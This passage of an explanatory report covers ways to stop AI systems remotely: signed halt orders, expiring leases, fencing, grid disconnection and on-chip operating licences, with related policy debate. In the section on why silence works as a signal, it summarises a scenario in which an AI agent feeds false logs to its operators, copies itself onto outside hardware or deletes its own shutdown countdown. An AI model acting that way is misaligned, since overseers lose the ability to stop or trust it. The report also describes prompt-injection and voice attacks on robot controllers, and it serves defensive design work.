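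American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last wagon sends information to the locomotive by radio and, as SecurityWeek explains, can also receive a command to apply the brakes at the rear. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that the link relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message by a known formula. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but it involves no secret, so an attacker with a software-controlled radio can calculate a correct one for a forged command.

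CISA says that a forged command could bring the train to a sudden stop or make its brakes fail. An attacker might therefore use an open stop channel to keep a train from stopping, so such a channel does not err only on the side of safety. When CISA last updated the advisory in September 2025, it knew of no attacks using the flaw, which could not be exploited over the internet. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said that no software fix was planned. The American railroads' trade association is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the existing devices.

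### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A designer can avoid both extremes by requiring little proof to stop a system and much more to start it. Operators can usually reverse a false halt, but a false start may do irreversible damage. Under this design, an impostor could interrupt the system's work but not use the system for their own purposes.

*AuthGuard-R* (September 2026) takes this approach with robots. Its few pre-approved emergency actions need no new signature, but mission actions must pass every check. They are rejected if information about the robot's state is out of date or the checking software has an error. Riskier actions need more people to approve them. One operator can authorise a trip along a public corridor, but entering a restricted area also requires a supervisor, and disabling a safety interlock may require a quorum. *AuthGuard-R* does not set a rule for restarting a halted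 machine, but the same scale could let any one of many employees stop a cluster and require several to restart it.

The evidence that the design works is preliminary. In 240 trials, injected instructions led two language models to propose 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the software rejected all 109. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions. The trials used symbolic descriptions of actions instead of a moving robot, and none of the six types of attack aimed simply to keep the robot stopped.

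In one early failure, a robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the signed policy omitted that condition, so the software accepted an unauthorised return. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition. Returning to a safe position is also one of the pre-approved emergency actions, so a single missing condition there could let an attacker control that action.

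### What free stopping costs

Anyone who can stop a system at will can deny its service to everyone else, and a slow restart makes this easier. If the system runs for an average time U before the next false order arrives, and each restart takes a time D, it is available for U/(U + D) of the time. With a false order after every 12 hours of running, a system that restarts in five minutes is available more than 99% of the time. Availability falls to 67% if the restart takes six hours, and to 14% if it takes three days to assemble a quorum. In the three-day case, an attacker could keep an expensive cluster idle for most of the year with about two messages a week. *AuthGuard-R* acknowledges that its security model does not prevent denial of service.

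Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested how easily an outsider could stop a robot by voice. They simulated a household robot whose language model received camera images and a transcript of the microphone's audio. The attacker needed only a cheap loudspeaker and a short phrase such as "robot must stop immediately". When the model was instructed to treat audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it.

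Instructing the models to be more suspicious did not solve the problem. Telling them to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average from 68% to 12%, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Under this instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warnings instead of doing its task. Telling the models to obey only registered voices left the average at 58%, because a written transcript contains no voice to recognise. A system has to check the sender before it converts the speech to text.

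Combining different warnings made the attack stronger. With Qwen3-VL, two different phrases stopped the robot in 90% of trials, while the same phrase played twice stopped it in 46%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated the two phrases as independent evidence of an emergency, although both came from the same source. Voting among channels has the same weakness when the channels share a cause, and here the attacker controls that cause. The experiment tested only the models' decisions and only defences written into their instructions. Voice recognition ahead of the model, or a separate hardware interlock, might work better.

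A designer could limit the damage by capping the number of unproven halt orders that the system will obey in a day. But an attacker could use up the allowance, and the system would then ignore any genuine order that lacked proof until the next day. It is safer to accept unproven halts only from a physical button on site, since an attacker would have to be there for every false halt, but this does not help anyone who needs to stop the system remotely.

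For remote orders, a better compromise is to require a credential that many people have. The operator could give every shift worker a key that can only stop the cluster. A stranger with a loudspeaker or a radio then couldn't stop it. A thief with one worker's key could cause false halts until the operator cancelled that key, but could not start anything. Each order would also show whose key had signed it, so the operator would know which key to cancel after the first false halt. Radio-stop tones don't identify the sender, and the man in Wrocław stopped trains for more than a year before the authorities caught him.

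## Systems that stop when permission lapses

An operating permission that expires can stop a system even when no halt order can reach it, but a broken link or a crashed server can also prevent renewal and stop a system that everybody wanted to keep running. How often that happens depends mainly on how long each permission lasts and what the system does when one expires.

### Dead-man's switches, heartbeats and leases

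The oldest version is the dead-man's switch. A train driver holds down a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on within seconds if the driver lets go. The driver renews the permission by staying at the controls.

A heartbeat is a short message that one machine sends another at regular intervals, say every ten seconds. Each message restarts a countdown on the receiving machine, which acts if the countdown reaches zero, after perhaps 30 seconds. In a halt channel, the issuer's server could send the heartbeats and the cluster could stop itself when they cease. In many systems, the working machine instead sends heartbeats to a supervisor, which has to stop the machine from outside if they cease.

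A lease is a credential with an expiry time. The cluster requests a new lease well before the current one expires. The issuer's server checks that nobody has withdrawn permission, then signs a reply valid for, for example, 24 hours. If no new lease arrives before the current one expires, the cluster stops itself. Chip licences that expire are also leases.

If a script approves every renewal request, someone still has to notice a problem and stop the renewals. If a person has to approve each request, the system also stops when nobody is paying attention, but someone who approves the same request every morning may soon stop reading it.

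### Why silence works as the signal

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, sets out six increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, and explains why each might fail. Several of the failures would keep a halt order from arriving or taking effect. The data centre's operator may be unwilling or unreachable, a single missed network path can defeat a disconnection, and the AI system might compromise the computers that would carry out the order. A lease handles these problems well, because an AI system that cuts its link to the issuer also cuts off its own renewals, and the lease runs out even if nobody can reach the operator.

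Leases do not help with other failures on the list. Copies of the system may already be running on hardware the developer does not control, where nothing checks for a lease. The system may also deceive the people who renew the lease. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent on rented servers that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while feeding false logs to the firm that runs it. That firm would have renewed a 24-hour lease every day in good faith. The countdown also has to run somewhere the AI system cannot alter, since an agent that administers its own server could delete the countdown program.

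### Choosing the length of a lease

Suppose each renewal starts a new lease of length T, and the cluster renews every R and keeps retrying if an attempt fails. The cluster can run for another T if the issuer withdraws permission just after a renewal, but only for T − R if the issuer withdraws it just before the next renewal is due. The delay before withdrawal takes effect is therefore between T − R and T, and averages T − R/2.

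The same margin protects the cluster from short outages. When the link fails, the current lease has at least T − R left, so an outage shorter than T − R never causes a false halt.

Suppose the link or the issuer's server fails 12 times a year, and the outages last two hours on average, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution (many short outages and a few long ones). The probability that an outage lasts longer than T − R hours is exp(−(T − R)/2), so the expected number of false halts a year is at most:

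12 × exp(−(T − R)/2)

This upper bound assumes that every outage begins at the worst moment, just before a renewal. If outages begin at random times, the expected number is lower:

(24/R) × (exp(−(T − R)/2) − exp(−T/2))

| Lease length T | Renewal interval R | Time for withdrawal to act | False halts a year, at most | False halts a year, outages at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 0.03 | 0.005 |
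| 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 to 6 hours | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5.5 to 6 hours | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Renewing more often is an easy improvement. With a six-hour lease, renewing every 30 minutes instead of every three hours cuts the upper bound on false halts from 2.7 to 0.8 a year, and withdrawal still takes at most six hours. However, the average withdrawal takes 5.75 hours instead of 4.5, because the cluster always holds a nearly new lease.

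The right lease length depends on how much a delayed shutdown costs. If a false halt costs $2m (an invented figure), switching from the 24-hour lease to the six-hour lease with three-hourly renewals adds about $2.8m a year in false halts, but withdrawing permission stops the system 13.5 hours sooner on average. If the issuer has good reason to withdraw permission once a year, the shorter lease is worth it when each hour of delay costs more than about $0.2m. If that happens only once a decade, the threshold rises to about $2m an hour.

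None of these leases is fast enough for an AI system that can do serious damage in minutes. A designer can combine the two methods, using a halt order to stop the cluster in seconds and a lease to limit how long the cluster can run if the order does not arrive.

The weakest assumption here is the distribution of outage lengths. Under the assumed exponential distribution, only about one outage in 400 lasts longer than 12 hours, but a storm or a severed cable can cut a link for days. An attacker who wants to stop the cluster can also choose how long the outage lasts, and needs to block renewals for at most the lease length, T. Designers should test a lease length against their own outage records and against an attacker who deliberately blocks renewals.

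### Clocks

A cluster with a slow clock runs past the end of its lease, and one with a fast clock stops too soon. Ordinary drift hardly matters, since a clock that gains or loses 100 parts per million is wrong by only about nine seconds after 24 hours. Tampering matters much more, because anyone who can set the cluster's clock back a week can run it for another week on an expired lease.

A timer that nobody can set is a safer way to measure elapsed time. The count should start when the cluster sends its request. If it started when the reply arrived, someone could extend the lease by holding back a signed reply and delivering it days later. Such timers usually return to zero when a machine reboots, so a reboot has to cancel the lease, or repeated reboots would keep it valid forever. This rule also causes false halts, because a cluster that loses power during a network outage cannot restart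 until it reaches the issuer.

### When a whole fleet expires at once

One issuer may serve thousands of clusters, and its failure affects all of them. Suppose they all hold 24-hour leases and renew at noon and midnight. If the issuer's server fails at 11 p.m. for 15 hours, every lease runs out at noon the next day and the whole fleet stops. If the same outage begins at 1 a.m., no cluster stops. If the clusters instead spread their renewals evenly over the 12 hours, a 15-hour outage always stops about a quarter of the fleet. The average number of false halts stays the same, but the company is much less likely to have every cluster stop at once.

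Stopping many clusters at once can also disturb the electricity grid. On 22 July 2026, after a power line failed in northern Virginia, data centres suddenly switched about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid to their own backup supplies. According to the regional grid operator, PJM, the first sites to switch raised the voltage on the grid, which caused others to switch. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability, but it had never seen a larger event of this kind. A large AI fleet whose leases expired together would remove demand just as abruptly, which is another reason to stagger the expiry times.

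Authorisation failed across Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. A policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly around the world and many requests failed.

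Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in some larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google said the program lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each machine waits for a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Clusters that have all lost contact with an issuer need the same feature. The disruption to customers lasted from just before 11 a.m. until after 6 p.m., according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

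Service Control in effect gave each new request a permission with no grace period. The main failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, according to BTW Media, which cites Google's report. A lease extends that protection to a system that needs regular approval, because the issuer can be down for hours before the system stops.

Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open", letting requests through when a check fails. That is reasonable for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for a few hours does limited harm. In a halt channel, failing open would give anyone who wanted to keep the system running a reason to crash the verifier. A cluster can instead keep running until its lease expires if the issuer does not answer, and stop immediately if the issuer sends a signed refusal.

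### What to do when the lease runs out

A full stop is the simplest response when permission expires, and the best one if stopping is safe. Milder responses make a false halt less damaging, as they do with halt orders, but they give a system more time to do harm after the issuer has withdrawn permission.

One alternative is to keep following the last valid instruction. Part of Google's network did this on 18 July 2025, when a disconnected device cut it off from its control system. *Google Cloud MAJOR*, a copy of the incident report, records that traffic was still flowing normally at 07:39. At 07:50 the network's layout changed, and the old instructions sent traffic along poor routes, causing congestion and lost data. An old instruction is safe only while conditions stay roughly the same. Conditions may stay stable for hours in a training run on a closed cluster, but an agent trading shares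 on the morning's instructions could be badly wrong by midday.

Politicians have begun to consider throttling as a middle course between running normally and stopping completely. According to DW, the proposed US kill switch for AI would have companies disable or throttle technical processes instead of pressing a physical switch. A lease can combine throttling with a full stop. Suppose a cluster renews every three hours, slows down if its last renewal is six hours old and stops if it is 24 hours old. With the same outages as before, it would slow down wrongly at most 2.7 times a year, and a false stop would be extremely rare. If each false slowdown costs $0.2m, the yearly cost is at most about $0.5m, compared with $5.4m for stopping completely after six hours. However, after a genuine withdrawal of permission, the cluster could run at reduced speed for 18 hours before stopping.

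A system can also pause and ask a person what to do, which works badly if many systems ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than people answered them, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

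The cars were waiting for approval, much as if their permission had expired. Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A company that planned to phone the supposed sender of every doubtful halt order would have the same problem if hundreds of clusters received such orders at once.

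Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut increased the need for help and also knocked out cellular networks needed to provide it. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed an "operational management failure" more than the cars' software, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

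Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, a much better safe state than standing in a junction. It has since begun giving them information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively". That moves them towards running by default, which should shorten the queue in the next power cut. It is little evidence of how they would cope with an earthquake, when the roads themselves may be damaged. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle one.

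### Making sure that a silent machine has stopped

When a lease expires, the issuer knows only that the system should have stopped. A broken timer or an altered verifier could leave it running.

Operators of ordinary server clusters have long had a version of this problem. Suppose two servers share a database and one stops sending heartbeats. It may have lost only its network connection, so if the other server takes over its work, both could write to the database at once. ClusterLabs' *Why Is Fencing Necessary?*, a guide to cluster software, calls this "split brain" and warns that it can corrupt the data.

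The usual solution is fencing, which stops a server from doing any work, even when it does not respond to commands. Most often, the cluster does this by cutting the server's power remotely. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* describes this as the only way to be completely sure the data is safe before another server uses it. Operators also use fencing when a program will not stop by any other means.

In a halt channel, a remotely controlled power switch could back up the lease in the same way. If a separate meter shows that a cluster is still drawing full power after its lease has expired, the issuer can switch the cluster off. Like any independent channel, the switch needs its own network connection and power supply.

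Fencing can cause false halts too. If the link between two healthy servers breaks, each stops receiving signals from the other and may cut the other's power. Packt, a publisher of technical manuals, recommends adding a shared disk to determine which server stays on. A third server would also work, because the two that can still communicate form a majority and can safely switch off the isolated one.

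### Why cutting grid power is not a dependable stop

A fencing switch sits between the server and all its sources of power. Disconnecting the building from the grid is much less effective, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when grid power fails. Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop" and cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

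In July 2026, data centres in Virginia disconnected themselves from the grid and switched to backup power while the grid could still supply them. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports preliminary findings that they returned within 30 minutes, so the event shows only that backup takes over quickly. A substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 is better evidence that backup can last. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* (Gottlieb) reports that, according to the state's environment department, data centres there used backup power for several days.

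Some new sites will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a risk-analysis firm is tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that will generate most of their power on site. Even cutting off that on-site supply may not shut a data centre down. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel generators.

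Backup power sometimes fails. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an external power disruption on 20 October 2026 made workloads in one of its UK zones unavailable, with the main effects lasting just over six hours. An official who cuts the grid connection therefore cannot know whether the data centre will stop in seconds, in several days or not at all. Stopping it reliably would mean shutting down the batteries and generators too, which takes the operator's cooperation or access to the site.

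The law makes grid disconnection even slower. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that this could take long enough for the AI system to copy itself elsewhere. An issuer who controls a lease only has to refuse the next renewal, but the lease must be in place before the emergency begins.

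## Operating licences built into AI chips

A manufacturer can build a lease into the chip before any emergency. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes security blocks that each stop part of the chip unless an authoriser has recently approved its use. The paper estimates the design's size and analyses attacks on it, but reports no prototype.

The main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Petrie also sets a second goal, that nobody should be able to exploit the blocks to keep legitimate owners from using their chips. The choice of default makes this second goal difficult.

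### From nonce to allowance

Each block stores a number called the usage allowance, which works like prepaid credit. It starts at zero when the chip powers on, and the block then goes through these steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed an agreement.
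2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits subtracts one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

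That logic can be very simple. A block might perform part of an addition, or send data packets left or right depending on the first digit of their address. If any such block stops working, the chip's results are wrong.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. Petrie expects more trouble from fitting thousands of extra circuits into the chip's layout, and from the years it takes to design new hardware and replace the old, than from the number of transistors.

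The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a block doesn't need a trustworthy clock. But an authoriser that refuses further licences knows how much more computing a chip can do, not when it will stop. An allowance sized for 24 hours at full load would last four days on a chip that is busy a quarter of the time. The allowance also needs a ceiling, because each licence adds to whatever is left. Without one, a chip that renewed on schedule but often stood idle would build up permission that the authoriser could not take back.

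### Why a blackout becomes a licensing event

Starting every chip with no allowance when it powers on is a good defence against theft. A thief has to unplug a chip to move it, which wipes its allowance, and a new chip leaves the factory with none.

If an honest owner's power fails for one second, a chip with three days of allowance loses all of it and cannot work again until its blocks have received new licences. Batteries that take over without a gap would prevent this, but the power disruption that made part of Google's UK cloud unavailable in October 2026 would probably have left every licensed chip there with no allowance. Routine maintenance has the same effect on a smaller scale. A server restarted to clear a fault needs new licences before it can rejoin a training run, and the other servers may have to wait for it.

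To show that nonces will almost never repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That makes two billion licences even on an ordinary day, or about 23,000 a second. (The five-year total is 3.65 trillion. The paper prints a figure ten times higher, but the error does not affect the argument.) With 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used for the 0.5% estimate, the rate would be about 230,000 a second.

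Ordinary servers can sign messages at these rates, but after a blackout all the requests come at once. The table shows how long an authoriser would need to restart chips with 1,000 blocks each if it did nothing else.

| Chips that lose power together | Licences needed | At 23,000 licences a second | At 230,000 licences a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
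| 1 million | 1 billion | 12 hours | 72 minutes |

An authoriser that buys only enough signing capacity for the average day would therefore take half a day to restart the whole fleet. It could keep spare capacity for restarts, or sign one list of nonces for each chip, which would cut the number of signatures a thousandfold. Each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own nonce was on the list.

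### When the network fails as well

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes two ways to handle a lost connection. The authoriser can issue licences that last for days, which gives engineers time to restore contact but, as with any lease, delays any withdrawal of permission. The nonces and licences can also travel by an emergency route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. Petrie estimates that the nonces from one chip take up about 10 kilobytes, so those from 100,000 chips would fit on a one-gigabyte memory stick.

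Licences that last for days help only if the chips stay powered. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, a courier has to carry the nonces to the authoriser and bring the licences back. If the power fails again during the trip, the blocks will generate new nonces and reject those licences, unless they can store a nonce through a power cut. The owner can't stockpile licences for emergencies, because each nonce is random and the authoriser can't sign it before the block generates it.

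In one of Petrie's alternative designs, each block makes its nonces from a permanent identifier and a counter. An authoriser could predict these nonces and sign a few licences in advance for use after a blackout, but it could not recall those licences if it later wanted the chip to stop.

The counter also has a limited life because it uses memory that can be written only once. Petrie suggests that 2,000 bits, one for each licence, are enough for daily licences over five years. Daily renewal uses 1,825 of them, leaving 175 for restarts, or roughly one every ten days. A chip that restarted more often would run out of bits early.

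Some data centres have no outside connection, to protect what is on their computers. Petrie acknowledges that their owners may object to sending out nonces, because the same route could leak data. These sites would probably always depend on couriers, so they would recover most slowly from a power cut.

### One faulty block is enough

Thousands of blocks make the lock hard to defeat, because an attacker must overcome most or all of them without damaging the chip. They also make false halts more likely because, as in one-of-two voting, a single block can stop the chip on its own.

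If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting a valid licence (an invented figure), a chip with 1,000 blocks would fail at about one renewal in 1,000, and a chip with 10,000 blocks at about one in 100. In a fleet of a million chips that renew twice a day, the 1,000-block version would cause about 2,000 false halts a day. A second attempt would clear many random errors, but not those caused by a manufacturing defect. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects chip makers to control the risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. A chip could instead tolerate some failed blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer to overcome.

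Petrie also recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge, some would share a secret key with the authoriser, and some would use no cryptography. A weakness in one method would then not unlock the chip, but a fault in any one kind of block, or in the service that issues its licences, would be enough to stop it. The kinds could also renew at different intervals, and Petrie suggests monthly licences for the blocks without cryptography. The chip stops when the first of its blocks runs out, so the monthly licences would matter only if the blocks with daily licences had failed to stop it.

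### Firmware licences and flexible guarantees

Petrie's earlier design, from 2024, put the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that a chip loads when it starts. The design required a chip that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, blocks a return to older versions, and has protected memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three features, so an update might have added licensing to existing chips within a year. The design was vulnerable to physical attack because an attacker had only one check to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch and the embedded blocks as a much more secure successor.

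Mistakes are easier to fix when the licence check is in firmware than when it is in silicon. If a faulty update made chips reject valid licences, the manufacturer could send out a corrected update, but nobody can update a public key or a faulty circuit that is fixed in silicon. However, whoever signs the firmware can change the licence check, and so has as much power over the chip as the authoriser.

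Petrie and three co-authors propose a third approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which adds a separate processor that outsiders can audit, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. This processor would check the accelerator's activity against rules that the parties can update, such as a limit on the computing used for training. A security block checks only whether the authoriser has approved the chip, so it would let a licensed chip run a dangerous training job until the allowance ran out. The flexible design could refuse that job and allow others, but it could also misclassify a permitted job as forbidden, which is a new kind of error. Petrie suggests that later security blocks might move in this direction, with licences that cover only particular models or approved work.

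Researchers have tested parts of these designs, but the parts closest to ordinary use can only report on a chip. NVIDIA now sells a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which uses attestation, a cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and running approved software. Attestation provides some of the information a licence server would need, but does not stop a chip that fails the check. The Princeton kill-switch circuit does stop the chip, but only in simulation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists unsolved problems including tampering by states, privacy for chip owners and the long lead time.

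### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

On-chip licensing would need the cooperation of the companies that design accelerators, and the largest of them, NVIDIA, has opposed remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that the company's chips contain such features and argued that they never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. NVIDIA therefore had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, although this does not make its technical arguments wrong.

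Reber argued mainly that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers would try to capture. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. It let officials unlock protected messages with stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' trust. He also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

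Petrie's design meets some of these objections. Its main type of block stores no secret that a thief could copy. Reber objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but a buyer could know about an operating licence and agree to it. The Clipper Chip gave officials access to the content of messages, which an operating licence doesn't require. But the thousands of blocks still depend on whoever signs their licences. If that party loses its keys or stops signing, every chip it serves will eventually halt. Petrie proposes sharing control of the keys among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would reduce this dependence but not remove it.

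A halt order is comparable to a parking brake, but a chip licence is more demanding for the owner. It is like having a car that needs the dealer's approval every few days, and again each time the driver switches off the engine.

Reber also listed uses of NVIDIA's processors, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A false halt there could kill a patient, so someone choosing the default for those machines would have good reason to let them keep running. That reason is much weaker for a cluster that trains language models. A licensing rule could cover only accelerators for AI data centres, as long as hospitals and airports did not come to depend on the same chips.

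### Tracking a chip without disabling it

Most of the political debate has been about a weaker measure, location verification. Advocates want it because chip smuggling is common and there are few inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that chips worth $1bn reached China in three months of 2025 despite US export controls. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

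One way to check a chip's location uses servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated such checks on H100 chips.

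A chip in the right place can also fail the test. A congested network slows the reply, which makes it look as if the chip might be farther away, and a broken link prevents any reply. The chip keeps running after it fails, so a mistake leads to an inquiry instead of an idle data centre. The issuer can therefore investigate every chip that stops answering, even on weak evidence. But a smuggled chip also keeps running until someone finds it.

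O'Gara and colleagues also treat location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms, but they add that the two could work together, with location checks showing which chips had reached a prohibited country and another mechanism deactivating them there. So the critics' fear that tracking could lead to disabling has some basis. Going from tracking to disabling would still be a big step with Petrie's design, because it needs new circuits in the chip, while location checks can use features that current chips already have.

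The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that attackers might use the mechanism itself to disrupt or disable chips. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the US and allied countries, so a flaw could affect government and military systems there. The risk depends on how the mechanism works. Software that can only send out measurements gives an attacker much less to exploit than a circuit designed to stop the chip, though the software could still reveal where sensitive chips are.

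### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department would also have had to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and could have required those it judged appropriate. This clause could have led to remote disabling, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cited it as a reason for concern.

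The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains this text, which leaves out the study of modifying chips. It also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.) This wording does not explicitly ban kill switches.

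Under the 2025 bill, an exporter had to tell the government if it obtained credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with, so a chip's failure to respond did not by itself require a report. The later June text lets the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A missing credential would therefore lead to a grace period and then a report, and the chip would keep running throughout.

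It is also more flexible about the mechanism. On-site inspections or regular declarations by a trusted company could meet the requirements, and the text does not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, or to exports of chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Most of the equipment on Reber's list would therefore fall outside the rules.

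NVIDIA has moved towards tracking its chips since 2025. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software, said the software could not change how a chip was set up or ran, and repeated that its chips had no kill switches. On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress over its compliance with export rules, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and would let customers verify each chip's identity and location for government audits.

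The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which carries a Reuters report, describes NVIDIA's new openness to export limits as a notable shift. An industry group that included NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But accepting a location check does not mean accepting an operating licence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed what it would do to a customer that failed to comply.

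By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final package. The sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

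If the final text follows the June version, the Commerce Department will have a year to write the first rules. Within two years it must also begin reviewing annually whether to strengthen them, and it may then require further mechanisms. The June text directs it to consider ways of preventing unauthorised use, so the argument over remote disabling could return during those reviews.

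## Lost, destroyed and stolen keys

If a company loses the key that signs its halt orders, nobody can stop its cluster remotely, because the cluster ignores orders it cannot verify. If the company loses the key that signs operating permissions, nobody can run the cluster once the current permission expires. A thief with the halt-order key, by contrast, can stop the cluster at will, and a thief with the permission key can keep it running after the company has decided to stop it.

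The loss of a permission key becomes apparent at the next renewal, but the loss of a halt-order key may go unnoticed until an emergency unless someone regularly signs a test order. Theft is harder to notice. A false halt reveals that an unauthorised person has the halt-order key, but licences signed with a stolen permission key look the same as genuine ones. A thief could also copy the permission key and destroy the original and its backups. Only the thief could then license the system, and they could demand a ransom for each renewal.

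### Backups, sealed devices and separate batches

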